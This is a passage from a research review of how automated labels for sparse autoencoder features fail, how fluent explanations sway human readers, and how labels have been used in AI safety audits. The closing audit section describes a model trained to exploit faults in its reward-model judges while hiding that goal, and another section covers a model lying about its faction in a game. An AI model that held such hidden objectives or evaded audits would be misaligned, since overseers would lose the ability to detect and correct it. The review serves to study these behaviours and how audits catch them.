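where R₀ is the share of the model's texts that contain the concept when the feature is switched off, and R_max is the highest share at any other setting. If the concept appeared in 10% of texts with the feature off and 25% at the best setting, faithfulness would be 0.15 / 0.90, or about 0.17.

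A reviewer can compare a label with every activating example and still not notice that it is wrong. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as third-person singular verbs. Passages written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles. The label matched the activating examples because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb. A label can also be wrong because the feature responds to something that merely accompanies the named concept, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* suggests of many supposed reasoning features.

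Other labels are correct for only some of the text they cover. Puri and colleagues describe a feature labeled "belt" that fires on the expression "under someone's belt". Its clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts will rarely use the idiom. Its responsiveness and purity were both high. Both are measured on real passages chosen by how strongly they activate the feature, so ordinary belts probably came up too rarely to affect the scores. A team that relied only on those measures would have accepted the label. This fault differs from a wrong label only in degree, since "belt" is also a poor guide to the feature.

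A test of this label should include passages about ordinary belts. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, systematically collect such counterexamples: sentences that closely resemble a feature's activating examples but do not activate it. They find that existing explainers tend to write labels that are too broad, and that easier tests hide this bias.

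A narrower label would solve the problem with the "belt" feature. It might also help with the features that miss Serbian, if someone tested enough languages to say which ones each feature works in. But rewording the labels would help little with the low-sensitivity features that Tian and colleagues found. Readers in their study could not distinguish the missed texts from the activating ones, so a better label would have no visible difference to describe.

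Rewording a label can also fail because the feature has no single meaning. Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature whose label correctly names its main concept but which also activates strongly on unrelated things, as shown by low purity. New passages that fit the label may well activate such a feature, so a test that uses only those passages would miss the fault. Someone also has to check what else activates the feature.

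One response is to list every meaning. Ma and colleagues write labels made up of separate components and refine them step by step, and Puri and colleagues accept a feature with several unrelated meanings as long as its label covers them all. A complete list would be accurate but less useful to someone who wants to use the feature to detect one thing, because each time it fired they would have to work out which meaning applied.

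The faults often occur together. In Karne's 60 misses, some features failed to fire on content that their labels named, and others had fired on content that their labels left out. Neither a single miss rate nor a reviewer's approval distinguishes these cases.

### Labels based on a feature's effect on the output

The low faithfulness scores are unsurprising, since explainers are usually given only the text that activates a feature. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write labels from the words that a feature makes more or less likely. One way to find these words is to compare the feature's direction with the model's output vocabulary, which takes a single matrix multiplication. Another is to amplify the feature and record which words change most in probability.

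Researchers tested each label by amplifying its feature while the model continued openings such as "I think". They repeated this with two random features and asked GPT-4o mini which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. For SAE features from Gemma 2 2B's main stream of activations, GPT-4o mini chose correctly for 49.2% of labels based on activating examples and 56.5% of those based on output vocabulary. If it guessed whenever it could not recognise the right set, it recognised the right set for about 24% and 35% of these labels, respectively.

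The two random features are a useful control because random directions often produced consistent effects in the study by Danilov and colleagues. Still, the model does not normally run with a feature held at a high value, so a label that passes this test may describe an effect that is weak or absent in ordinary use.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also gave the labels an easy test on inputs. Another language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the same type of feature, only about 57% of the public labels based on activating examples passed. About 67% passed when the explainer was given both the activating examples and the output words the feature affects, so information about a feature's effect on the output also improved descriptions of its inputs.

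They then compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 46% they were related, either because one was more general or because each described a different side of the feature. In the other 13% they had no clear connection. In one of the paper's examples, a feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. The connection makes sense given phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", but someone who saw only one side of the evidence could approve the label for that side without knowing that it left out the other.

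Labels based on outputs can reveal inputs that activate a feature even when none are on record. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled SAE features that Neuronpedia listed as "dead", meaning they had never fired on the text searched for examples. Prompts built from the words that these features affect, or from labels based on those words, activated 62% of the dead features from the main stream of activations but only 9% of those from another part of the network. Most of the features that activated did so on a prompt with just one ordinary token after the beginning-of-text marker.

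## Cases in which a convincing label led to a wrong conclusion

A faulty label does the most damage when someone draws a conclusion from it. Researchers documented this problem before language models wrote labels, in a study where people read the activating sentences themselves. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for neurons with a clear meaning in BERT. They found patterns that were clear and consistent in one collection of text and changed completely in the next, and called this an "interpretability illusion". (The dispute over activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, uses "illusion" for something else: a patch that changes the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.)

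### One neuron and three patterns

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. They summarised each sentence as 768 numbers from BERT's last layer and treated each number as a neuron. For each neuron, they listed the ten sentences from a collection that produced the highest values.

The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked what particular songs mean. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date, such as the day in 1940 when a British pilot rammed a German bomber. In the novels, they described people taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had looked at only one of these collections would have had a convincing description of the neuron that did not fit the others.

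The researchers annotated the sentences themselves, with two people judging each set of ten. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether these were top sentences or chosen at random. They also annotated the top sentences for random directions, which combine all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
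|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The annotators agreed on 23 of the 25 neuron sets. If the two disagreements were in opposite directions, kappa was about 0.70, which is as good as in many of the studies of labels. But a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, though with only 25 sets this average must be based on few neurons. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern was not evidence that BERT used the neuron for anything.

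Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, the four collections occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so a neuron's highest values in each collection come from different kinds of sentence. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its 768 activation values. Second, sentences with similar content lie close together within a region, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a theme. Third, the annotators sometimes saw patterns in random sentences, and some did so far more readily than others. One averaged 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

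Some neurons' values were related to the frequency of particular words in all four collections. The researchers divided each collection into fifths by a neuron's value and counted common words in each fifth. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's value for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with about 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections, but chance would produce almost none. The top ten sentences were a poor way to find these more general relationships, because sentences usually have several things in common.

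### What a fluent label adds

The annotators saw all ten sentences and could either mark the ones that fitted a pattern or answer that there was no pattern. In the neuron sets where they found a pattern, an average of 6.8 sentences fitted it.

Suppose an explainer now labels neuron 221 using only the Quora questions and writes "questions about the meaning of a song". That label leaves out the examples that did not fit and the source they all came from. A scorer then tests the label on more Quora questions. The label gets a high score because the questions with the highest values ask about songs, while the random ones ask about jobs or physics. The same procedure on Wikipedia could give a high score to "sentences that begin with a date". A reader who sees either label with its score has more reason to feel confident than the annotators had, but no more evidence about what the neuron does on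 text from other sources.

That example is hypothetical, and current pipelines draw on more varied text, but the same thing can happen there when one use of a word is much more common than the others. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe a feature of Llama 3.1 8B that OpenAI's o4-mini labelled "references to coffee". The feature fires on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Coffee comes up much more often than coffins, so o4-mini was probably given few, if any, examples that did not fit the label.

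An intervention can appear to confirm a wrong label. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". A researcher who relied on the label would have tried prompts about drinks, probably seen coffee disappear from the answers, and concluded that the feature represents coffee. Because researchers use the label to choose prompts, the test can repeat the bias in the examples.

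Fluent wording can make a simple pattern sound like an abstract idea. Ronge and colleagues describe a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" that fires on the word "exposure" in any sense, including in photography. Another feature, supposedly about climate change, fires on more than 96% of all tokens. They chose these cases to illustrate the problem and also found features whose labels held up, so the examples don't show how often labels are wrong.

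### "Reasoning" features that respond to phrases

The way researchers select features can mislead them even when no language model writes the label. Several groups have looked for the features behind a model's reasoning by selecting those that fire more strongly on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text, and they call these "reasoning features". But such solutions also contain many stock phrases, such as "wait" and "first, I need to". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests whether the features respond to these phrases rather than to reasoning.

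The researchers took 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning and 1,000 of general web text, each up to 64 tokens long. They ranked features by Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

d = (average activation on reasoning − average activation on other text) / pooled standard deviation

They kept the top 100 features for each configuration, a combination of model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking method. In the 14 main configurations, which used two Gemma 3 models and a DeepSeek model, the average d of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. That is conventionally a medium to large difference, and a researcher could easily take it as proof that the features are about reasoning.

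For each feature, the researchers then found the tokens on which it fired most strongly and inserted a few into passages of ordinary text. The simplest method put three tokens at the start, while others scattered them through the passage or inserted short phrases. If a feature tracks reasoning, adding three such tokens should hardly change its activation. The table totals the results for the 1,400 candidates in the main configurations, counting a feature each time it was selected. For each candidate, it uses the insertion method that had the largest effect.

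| Rise in activation | Cohen's d | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 364 (26%) |

The paper reports that 45% to 90% of candidates activated after the insertion across 22 configurations, but that range fits the 14 main configurations. The range for all 22 is 43% to 96%. These percentages include small rises in activation. The share of candidates with a large rise was 23% to 66% in the main configurations and 1% to 8% in two older Gemma 2 models.

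Inserting words can also raise activation without fully reproducing the effect of reasoning. For one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on real reasoning, so the last two nearly matched. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure activation after the insertion was only about half its level on real reasoning.

### Counterexamples for the remaining candidates

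The researchers tested 248 of the 364 candidate features that inserted words had not activated. Gemini 3 Pro examined each feature's strongest examples and guessed what it was detecting. It then wrote text that fitted the guess but involved no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning passages. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini made up to ten attempts, stopping once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

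It judged none of the 248 features to be genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases. One feature fired on instructions for packing china, apparently because they contained "separately" and "individually". Another fired on a first-person account of assembling a bookshelf, but not on an impersonal solution to a problem about sharing four bananas between two friends.

The paraphrases are better evidence than the texts about china and bookshelves. Working out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf is arguably reasoning, so a feature that fires on it may not be a false positive. It is much harder to explain why a reasoning feature would stop firing on a division problem when someone removes the word "I". Still, Gemini had many chances to find a few failures, and it both wrote the tests and judged the results. Running the same search on features with an uncontroversial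 meaning would show how often a good feature passes.

The paper also offers a mathematical reason why SAEs might pick up phrases. It describes the model's activation on a reasoning passage as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction for a fixed cue such as "wait", and g is random variation spread evenly over many other directions, for all the ways of wording the same reasoning. A penalty of strength λ on active entries moves each entry towards zero by λ/2 and removes any entry smaller than that. Suppose that a and b are both 1, λ/2 is 0.2, and the variation covers 100 directions. The cue's entry shrinks from 1 to 0.8, keeping 64% of its squared size. The other entries have a typical size of only 0.1, so the penalty removes most of them, and only about 1% of their total squared size survives. The calculation is for an idealised problem and not a trained SAE, but it shows how a phrase could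 get its own feature while the reasoning that accompanies it does not.

Earlier studies had supported their "reasoning" labels by amplifying the features, which made models reason at greater length and with more confidence. The researchers reply that amplifying a feature for "wait" would make a model write "wait" more often, and that a model already tends to reconsider after writing that word. When they amplified each of three candidate features in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The paper's abstract describes the effects of steering as minimal, which does not fit the drops to 13.6% and 20.2%. The drops are not evidence that the features represent reasoning, since strongly altering a model's activations can damage its answers in many ways.

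The experiments cover single features chosen by contrasting two kinds of text. The researchers accept that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one feature could respond to both a phrase and some aspect of reasoning.

### Accurate labels for networks that have learned nothing

A label can correctly describe when a feature fires and still lead to a wrong conclusion about the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. Some of the random versions had the parameter values from before training, and others had random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained values.

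Llama 3.1 70B labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE. The main score was the area under the curve for fuzzing, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower, and Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study of one-layer models also found a clear difference. Measures of how well the SAE rebuilt the model's activations often did not distinguish trained from random networks either.

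The random networks did well because they still process real text. A network with random parameters first turns the word "papers" into the same list of numbers every time it appears, and the random layers that transform this list preserve enough of it for an SAE to give the word its own feature. One such feature in an untrained network has a label that begins 'The word "papers"', and its top examples all contain the word. The label seems to be right, but a researcher who took the feature as evidence that the model had learned about academic papers would be wrong, because the model had learned nothing.

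Heap and colleagues confirmed that the scores depend on this consistency by giving the trained model a fresh list of random numbers each time a word appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance.

Other labels from the random networks described single words as abstract categories. One feature's three strongest examples contain "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer said the feature represented nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". Heap and colleagues do not give a separate score for that label, so it may be one of those that scored badly.

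One measure did help to tell the networks apart. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i, taken over its top examples. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as activation spreads over more tokens. In trained models, entropy increased in deeper layers, as one would expect if later features respond to more general ideas. In the random networks it tended to stay low.

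High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, because the model that received fresh random numbers for every word had the highest entropy. The trained networks stood out because some of their features had both high entropy and high scores, meaning that they fired on many different tokens and one label still described them well. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. They conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs have found something the model learned. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

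### "Deception" features and reports of experience

A more recent claim about model behaviour depends heavily on what a few labels mean, although no one has shown it to be wrong. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told models to focus on their own focusing, then asked about their experience. Most of the models usually described having an experience after this prompt and denied having any after other prompts.

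Berg and colleagues steered features inside Llama 3.3 70B to test whether the model was roleplaying when it reported being conscious. They chose features with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", and changed two to four of them at a time. The model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed the features, and in 16% of 50 when they amplified them. They suggest that, taken at face value, this means models may be roleplaying when they deny having experience rather than when they report it.

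That reading assumes the labels correctly describe what the features do to the model's own answers. One of the six features that Berg and colleagues tested individually is labeled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". If the label described the feature's effect, amplifying it should make the model hide that it is a machine. Instead, amplifying it made the model more likely to deny being conscious, typically by calling itself a machine or a program. Berg and colleagues treat the surprising direction of the results as a discovery about the model, but it could equally mean that the labels are wrong.

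The researchers also tested the features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model's average truthfulness was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and it was higher with suppression in 28 of 29 categories. Steering the features had little systematic effect on violent, sexual or other content that models are trained to refuse, which makes it less likely that suppression only weakened the model's training to deny consciousness.

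But a model can repeat a misconception without deceiving anyone, and amplifying the features might lower its accuracy simply by disrupting the model. A more direct test would check whether the features fire when the model knowingly gives a false answer, and whether they fire during its ordinary denials of consciousness. Steering unrelated features equally strongly would also help, since Danilov and colleagues found that even random directions often have consistent effects.

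*The Secret Agenda* (2025), published a month earlier, gives some reason to doubt the labels. Researchers had the same Llama model play a game in which it lied about its faction. They searched for features labelled as related to deception and turned them fully down and fully up. None of these changes stopped the lying, even when the feature had the same "tactical deception" label that Berg and colleagues used. The researchers suggest that the SAE may not capture how the model deceives, or that the labels may be inaccurate.

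The two experiments used different tasks and steering strengths, so both results could be correct. A feature might contribute to some kinds of deception and not others. Or it might respond to deception as a topic, such as in crime stories, and have no role in the model's own lies. In that case, suppressing it would make no difference to the game, and its effect on answers about consciousness would need another explanation.

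## Experiments on how readers respond to fluent explanations

Most evidence on how written explanations change readers' judgment comes from controlled experiments on tasks other than judging feature labels, such as trivia questions and exam problems. A direct test would show researchers true labels for some features and false labels for others, assigned at random, and count how many false labels they accepted. A search found no such test.

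A few studies come close to testing how people respond to fluent feature labels. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recruited 21 people to describe two features of an image model and predict where they would fire, but the participants worked from their own descriptions rather than from labels they were given. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) tested whether explanations based on SAE features help an auditor spot a biased model, but the auditor was the language model Qwen3-14B. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) also used language models as readers. Explanations of energy forecasts made these readers more confident but not more accurate, and a control with placebo explanations showed that the extra confidence came from the presence of text rather than its content.

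### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest relevant experiment on people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional language model. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers included a paragraph of explanation written by ChatGPT, whether the answer was right or wrong, and some included three links to real sources. Each participant saw every combination of correctness, explanation and links once, and never learned which answers were right.

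The table gives the share of participants whose final answer matched Theta's.

| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the team chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the differences between rows are more informative. An explanation raised agreement with wrong answers from 73% to 80% and with right answers from 70% to 79%, averaged over answers with and without sources. The explanations therefore made people more willing to accept an answer without making them much better at telling right from wrong.

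The participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Responses with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. In studies that ask people how convincing a label is, the ratings could similarly fail to separate true labels from false ones.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves with facts that refuted the answer. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

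In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested high-school graduates on entrance-exam problems in science and mathematics that few of them could solve. An explanation arguing for the AI's answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 74% and of wrong answers from 54% to 58%. With only 25 people in each group, the increase for wrong answers could easily be chance. The model that wrote these explanations had not produced the answers, just as most feature labels are written by a model other than the one they describe. Participants still said that 83% of the explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces from the model that had produced the answers.

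### What expert readers went by

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people with more relevant skill. In their trivia tournament, 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI agents. In one type of question, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving a final answer. The agents' help raised the teams' accuracy from 42.8% on first answers to 81.7% on final answers.

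The researchers measured 57 properties of each explanation and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the agent was right and whether the team chose its answer. The best predictors of a right answer included how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). The team's choice was predicted by more superficial properties, such as the presence of quotations (70%), similarity in meaning (66%) and word overlap (63%). Only one property, whether the explanation was grounded in evidence, was among the six best predictors of both outcomes.

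This comparison is weaker evidence against the players' judgment than it seems. A language model rated the explanations for understanding and coherence, and it may have given higher ratings when it recognised the right answer. The results are also correlations, so the players may have valued something else that accompanied the quotations. A member of the research team also reviewed recordings of teams changing their answers. The teams cited an explanation as their reason in only 4.4% of cases, compared with 54.8% for agreement between AI agents and 35.0% for their own knowledge.

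If researchers do rely on word overlap, they will judge feature labels poorly, because even an overly broad label such as "the word 'stop'" repeats the highlighted word in every activating example.

### Explanations that are partly correct

Many labels are roughly right, so it matters how much accuracy an explanation can lose before it stops being useful. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. The class depended on whether a peak or a valley had been added to one stretch of 30 of the graph's 200 points. Random ups and downs made this stretch hard to spot, but a heatmap showed participants where to look.

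One group saw heatmaps in the right place. The other three saw every heatmap shifted sideways to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it. They also described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the correct stretch | Average share of test predictions correct | People who named the right pattern |
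|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so heatmaps with 70% overlap were almost useless, and reducing the overlap to 55% made no meaningful difference. Reducing it from 85% to 70% did lower accuracy. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7.

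With less correct heatmaps, people's sense of understanding fell much less than their accuracy. When the heatmaps were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and 37% still agreed at 55% overlap, where the group's predictions were barely better than guessing. Ratings of the explanations were related to accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, but only 12 of them named the right pattern, while 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none.

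The 70% figure should not be used as a pass mark for labels, because a shifted heatmap can miss a narrow peak altogether, while a label that is too broad still covers the passages on which the feature fires. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether a poor explanation is worse than none. Its more general result is that people may feel they understand a system even when their explanation no longer helps them predict what it does.

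### How far this carries over to feature labels

Interpretability researchers know that labels can be wrong, and they can look at a feature's activating examples. The trivia players show how far prior knowledge can protect a reader. Teams whose first answer was right kept it 98% of the time. But in about half of all cases, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in one. Teams then adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time, although the agents were right in only 73.4% of those cases. A researcher who meets an unfamiliar feature is closer to the second situation, because they know nothing yet about that feature, even if they know a great deal about SAEs.

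*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found a similar problem among experts using a model that explains its predictions through named concepts. Experts who could only read the concepts followed the model 81% of the time, although it was right about 70% of the time. Those who could also correct the concepts followed it 66% of the time at first, and were more accurate. Named concepts resemble feature labels more closely than a paragraph about Brazil does. The result suggests that experts benefit from being able to test an explanation as well as read it.

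Access to evidence helps readers only if they look at it. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Participants opened sources in about 26% of the tasks that offered them, compared with 64% in an earlier study by the same team, in which 16 people thought aloud on a video call. The two studies differed in other ways, but being watched probably made people more careful. Recorded sessions with experts may therefore show more checking than a researcher does when skimming a hundred labels alone. The most readily available evidence for a label is also usually more top activating examples, which can share the label's bias.

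Researchers also get little feedback. Gor and colleagues found that when the two agents disagreed, teams chose the right one more often as the tournament went on, improving from 27.1% to 75.0%. Those players could see which agents had given wrong answers, whereas someone who accepts a false label usually finds out only if a later experiment fails, and may then blame something else. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an SAE study of GPT-2 small, one person interpreted labels written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The paper warns that those labels may be wrong.

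The effects are unlikely to be the same size for feature labels, because the experiments used deliberately difficult questions and made half of the answers wrong. None of the experiments varied fluency alone. Still, researchers who skim labels will probably accept too many false ones, and their confidence will probably be a poor guide to which labels are false. Researchers who test each label on new text should accept far fewer false ones.

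### Tested remedies and their costs

Showing the evidence before the label is an appealing remedy, particularly since an expert in the DECODE sessions who read the machine consensus first went on to reject good labels. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest placing sources above explanations but did not test it. The closest comparison in their data is between sources with an explanation and sources alone. Removing the explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by 8.7 percentage points, but it also reduced agreement with right answers by 6.5. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, the gain equals the loss when

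8.7 × w = 6.5 × (1 − w)

which gives a w of about 0.43. By these figures, hiding the explanation improves overall accuracy only if more than 43% of the answers are wrong. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to about 20%. Delaying a label might cost less than hiding it, because the reader still gets to see it.

Participants who opened a source also took longer, spending 2.1 minutes on a question compared with 1.1 minutes for those who had sources but did not open them. When Theta was wrong, 37% of those who opened a source answered correctly, compared with 24% of those who did not. Participants chose whether to open a source, so the sources may not account for all of this difference.

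Another remedy is to show people arguments both for and against the AI's answer. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw both accepted 46.9% of wrong answers and 67.7% of right ones, while people who saw only supporting arguments accepted 58.0% and 74.0%. Palod and colleagues conclude that two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even an 11-point difference could be due to chance.

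Disagreement can also make people reject good advice. In the trivia tournament, teams switched 82% of the time when both agents gave the same right answer, but only 45% of the time when the agents disagreed, even if one of them was right. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time. Karne found that two explainers that read the same examples often write the same label. Showing both labels would therefore reveal few of the errors they share, and could make a reader more confident in those errors.

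Designers can also make readers commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. According to research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), this reduces overreliance more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But three similar measures failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent. Users also often considered the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to earlier research cited in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

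*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three additions to an AI's advice: a warning to verify it, highlighting of uncertain words, and hints that left out the final answer. These reduced reliance on bad advice but generally reduced reliance on good advice too. Only the warning helped people distinguish good advice from bad, and only on logic questions from a law-school admission test. The hints made people rely more on their own judgment when it was correct, but took significantly longer to process. All 400 participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the experiment cannot show the effect of answering first.

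Predictions may work better for feature labels than for trivia, because readers can check predictions about features immediately. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. On Neuronpedia, a researcher can write down whether a feature should fire on a sentence, type the sentence in and see the result within seconds, which is far quicker than labelling the feature from scratch. But the sentences have to go beyond the label's obvious meaning, or a faulty label such as "references to coffee" will pass.

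## How safety audits have used feature labels

A safety audit searches a model for unwanted goals or behaviour, usually before release. Auditors can use a label as a lead to decide where to look next, or as evidence for a conclusion about the model. A wrong label wastes time when used as a lead, but it can put a wrong finding into a safety report when used as evidence. In the audits that Anthropic has described in detail, labels and similar machine-written text worked best as leads, and the most convincing conclusion rested on training data that the auditors found afterwards.

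### The hidden-objective exercise

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, led by Samuel Marks, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a later set of tests for auditing tools. This shows that an audit can uncover a planted objective, but the number of successful teams doesn't measure how much feature labels helped. Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents, which made it possible to compare tools.

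*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the audited model as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the automatic judges that score a model's answers during training. Its developers first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an audit must establish that the model knows it is exploiting faults in its judges, not just list its odd habits.

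In an experiment by Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2025), agents succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the invented study. They failed with an SAE trained on text without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful SAE worked partly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. Auditors of a real model may not have such documents or know which ones matter.

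When they repeated the exercise with an SAE trained on general text, it did not reliably help the agents in any condition. The agents' reports cited features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting reward models. The labels for those habits may all have been accurate, but they would not show why the model had the habits, and no one can label a feature that the SAE never learned.

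Auditors may also find that the most active features are the hardest to label. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured a feature's "dominance" on an input as

ρ = |f| / Σ |fⱼ|

where f is the feature's activation and the sum runs over all the SAE's features. In the hundreds of SAEs they evaluated, the most dominant features were systematically less interpretable and more likely to duplicate one another. The ten features that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of all activation, even though each SAE had thousands of features. An average label score gives these ten no more weight than ten features that hardly ever fire, so it can overstate the quality of the labels an auditor will actually read. Zhang and Wang recommend checking for this before anyone uses an SAE to explain or change a model's behaviour. Dominance measures only a share of activation, though,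 and a dominant feature need not have much effect on the output.

### Turning a whole activation into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe a model's activations without a fixed list of features. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study, one of them cut short. The "verbalizer" receives the activation for one token at one layer and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The "reconstructor" reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error

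L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the text and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as 1 − L/V, where V is the error from guessing the average activation every time. That guess scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An NLA's text is harder to test than a feature label because it describes one token on one occasion, while a label makes a general claim that anyone can test on new passages. The training objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. The text is readable because both models first learned from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and the style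 of those summaries persisted through later training.

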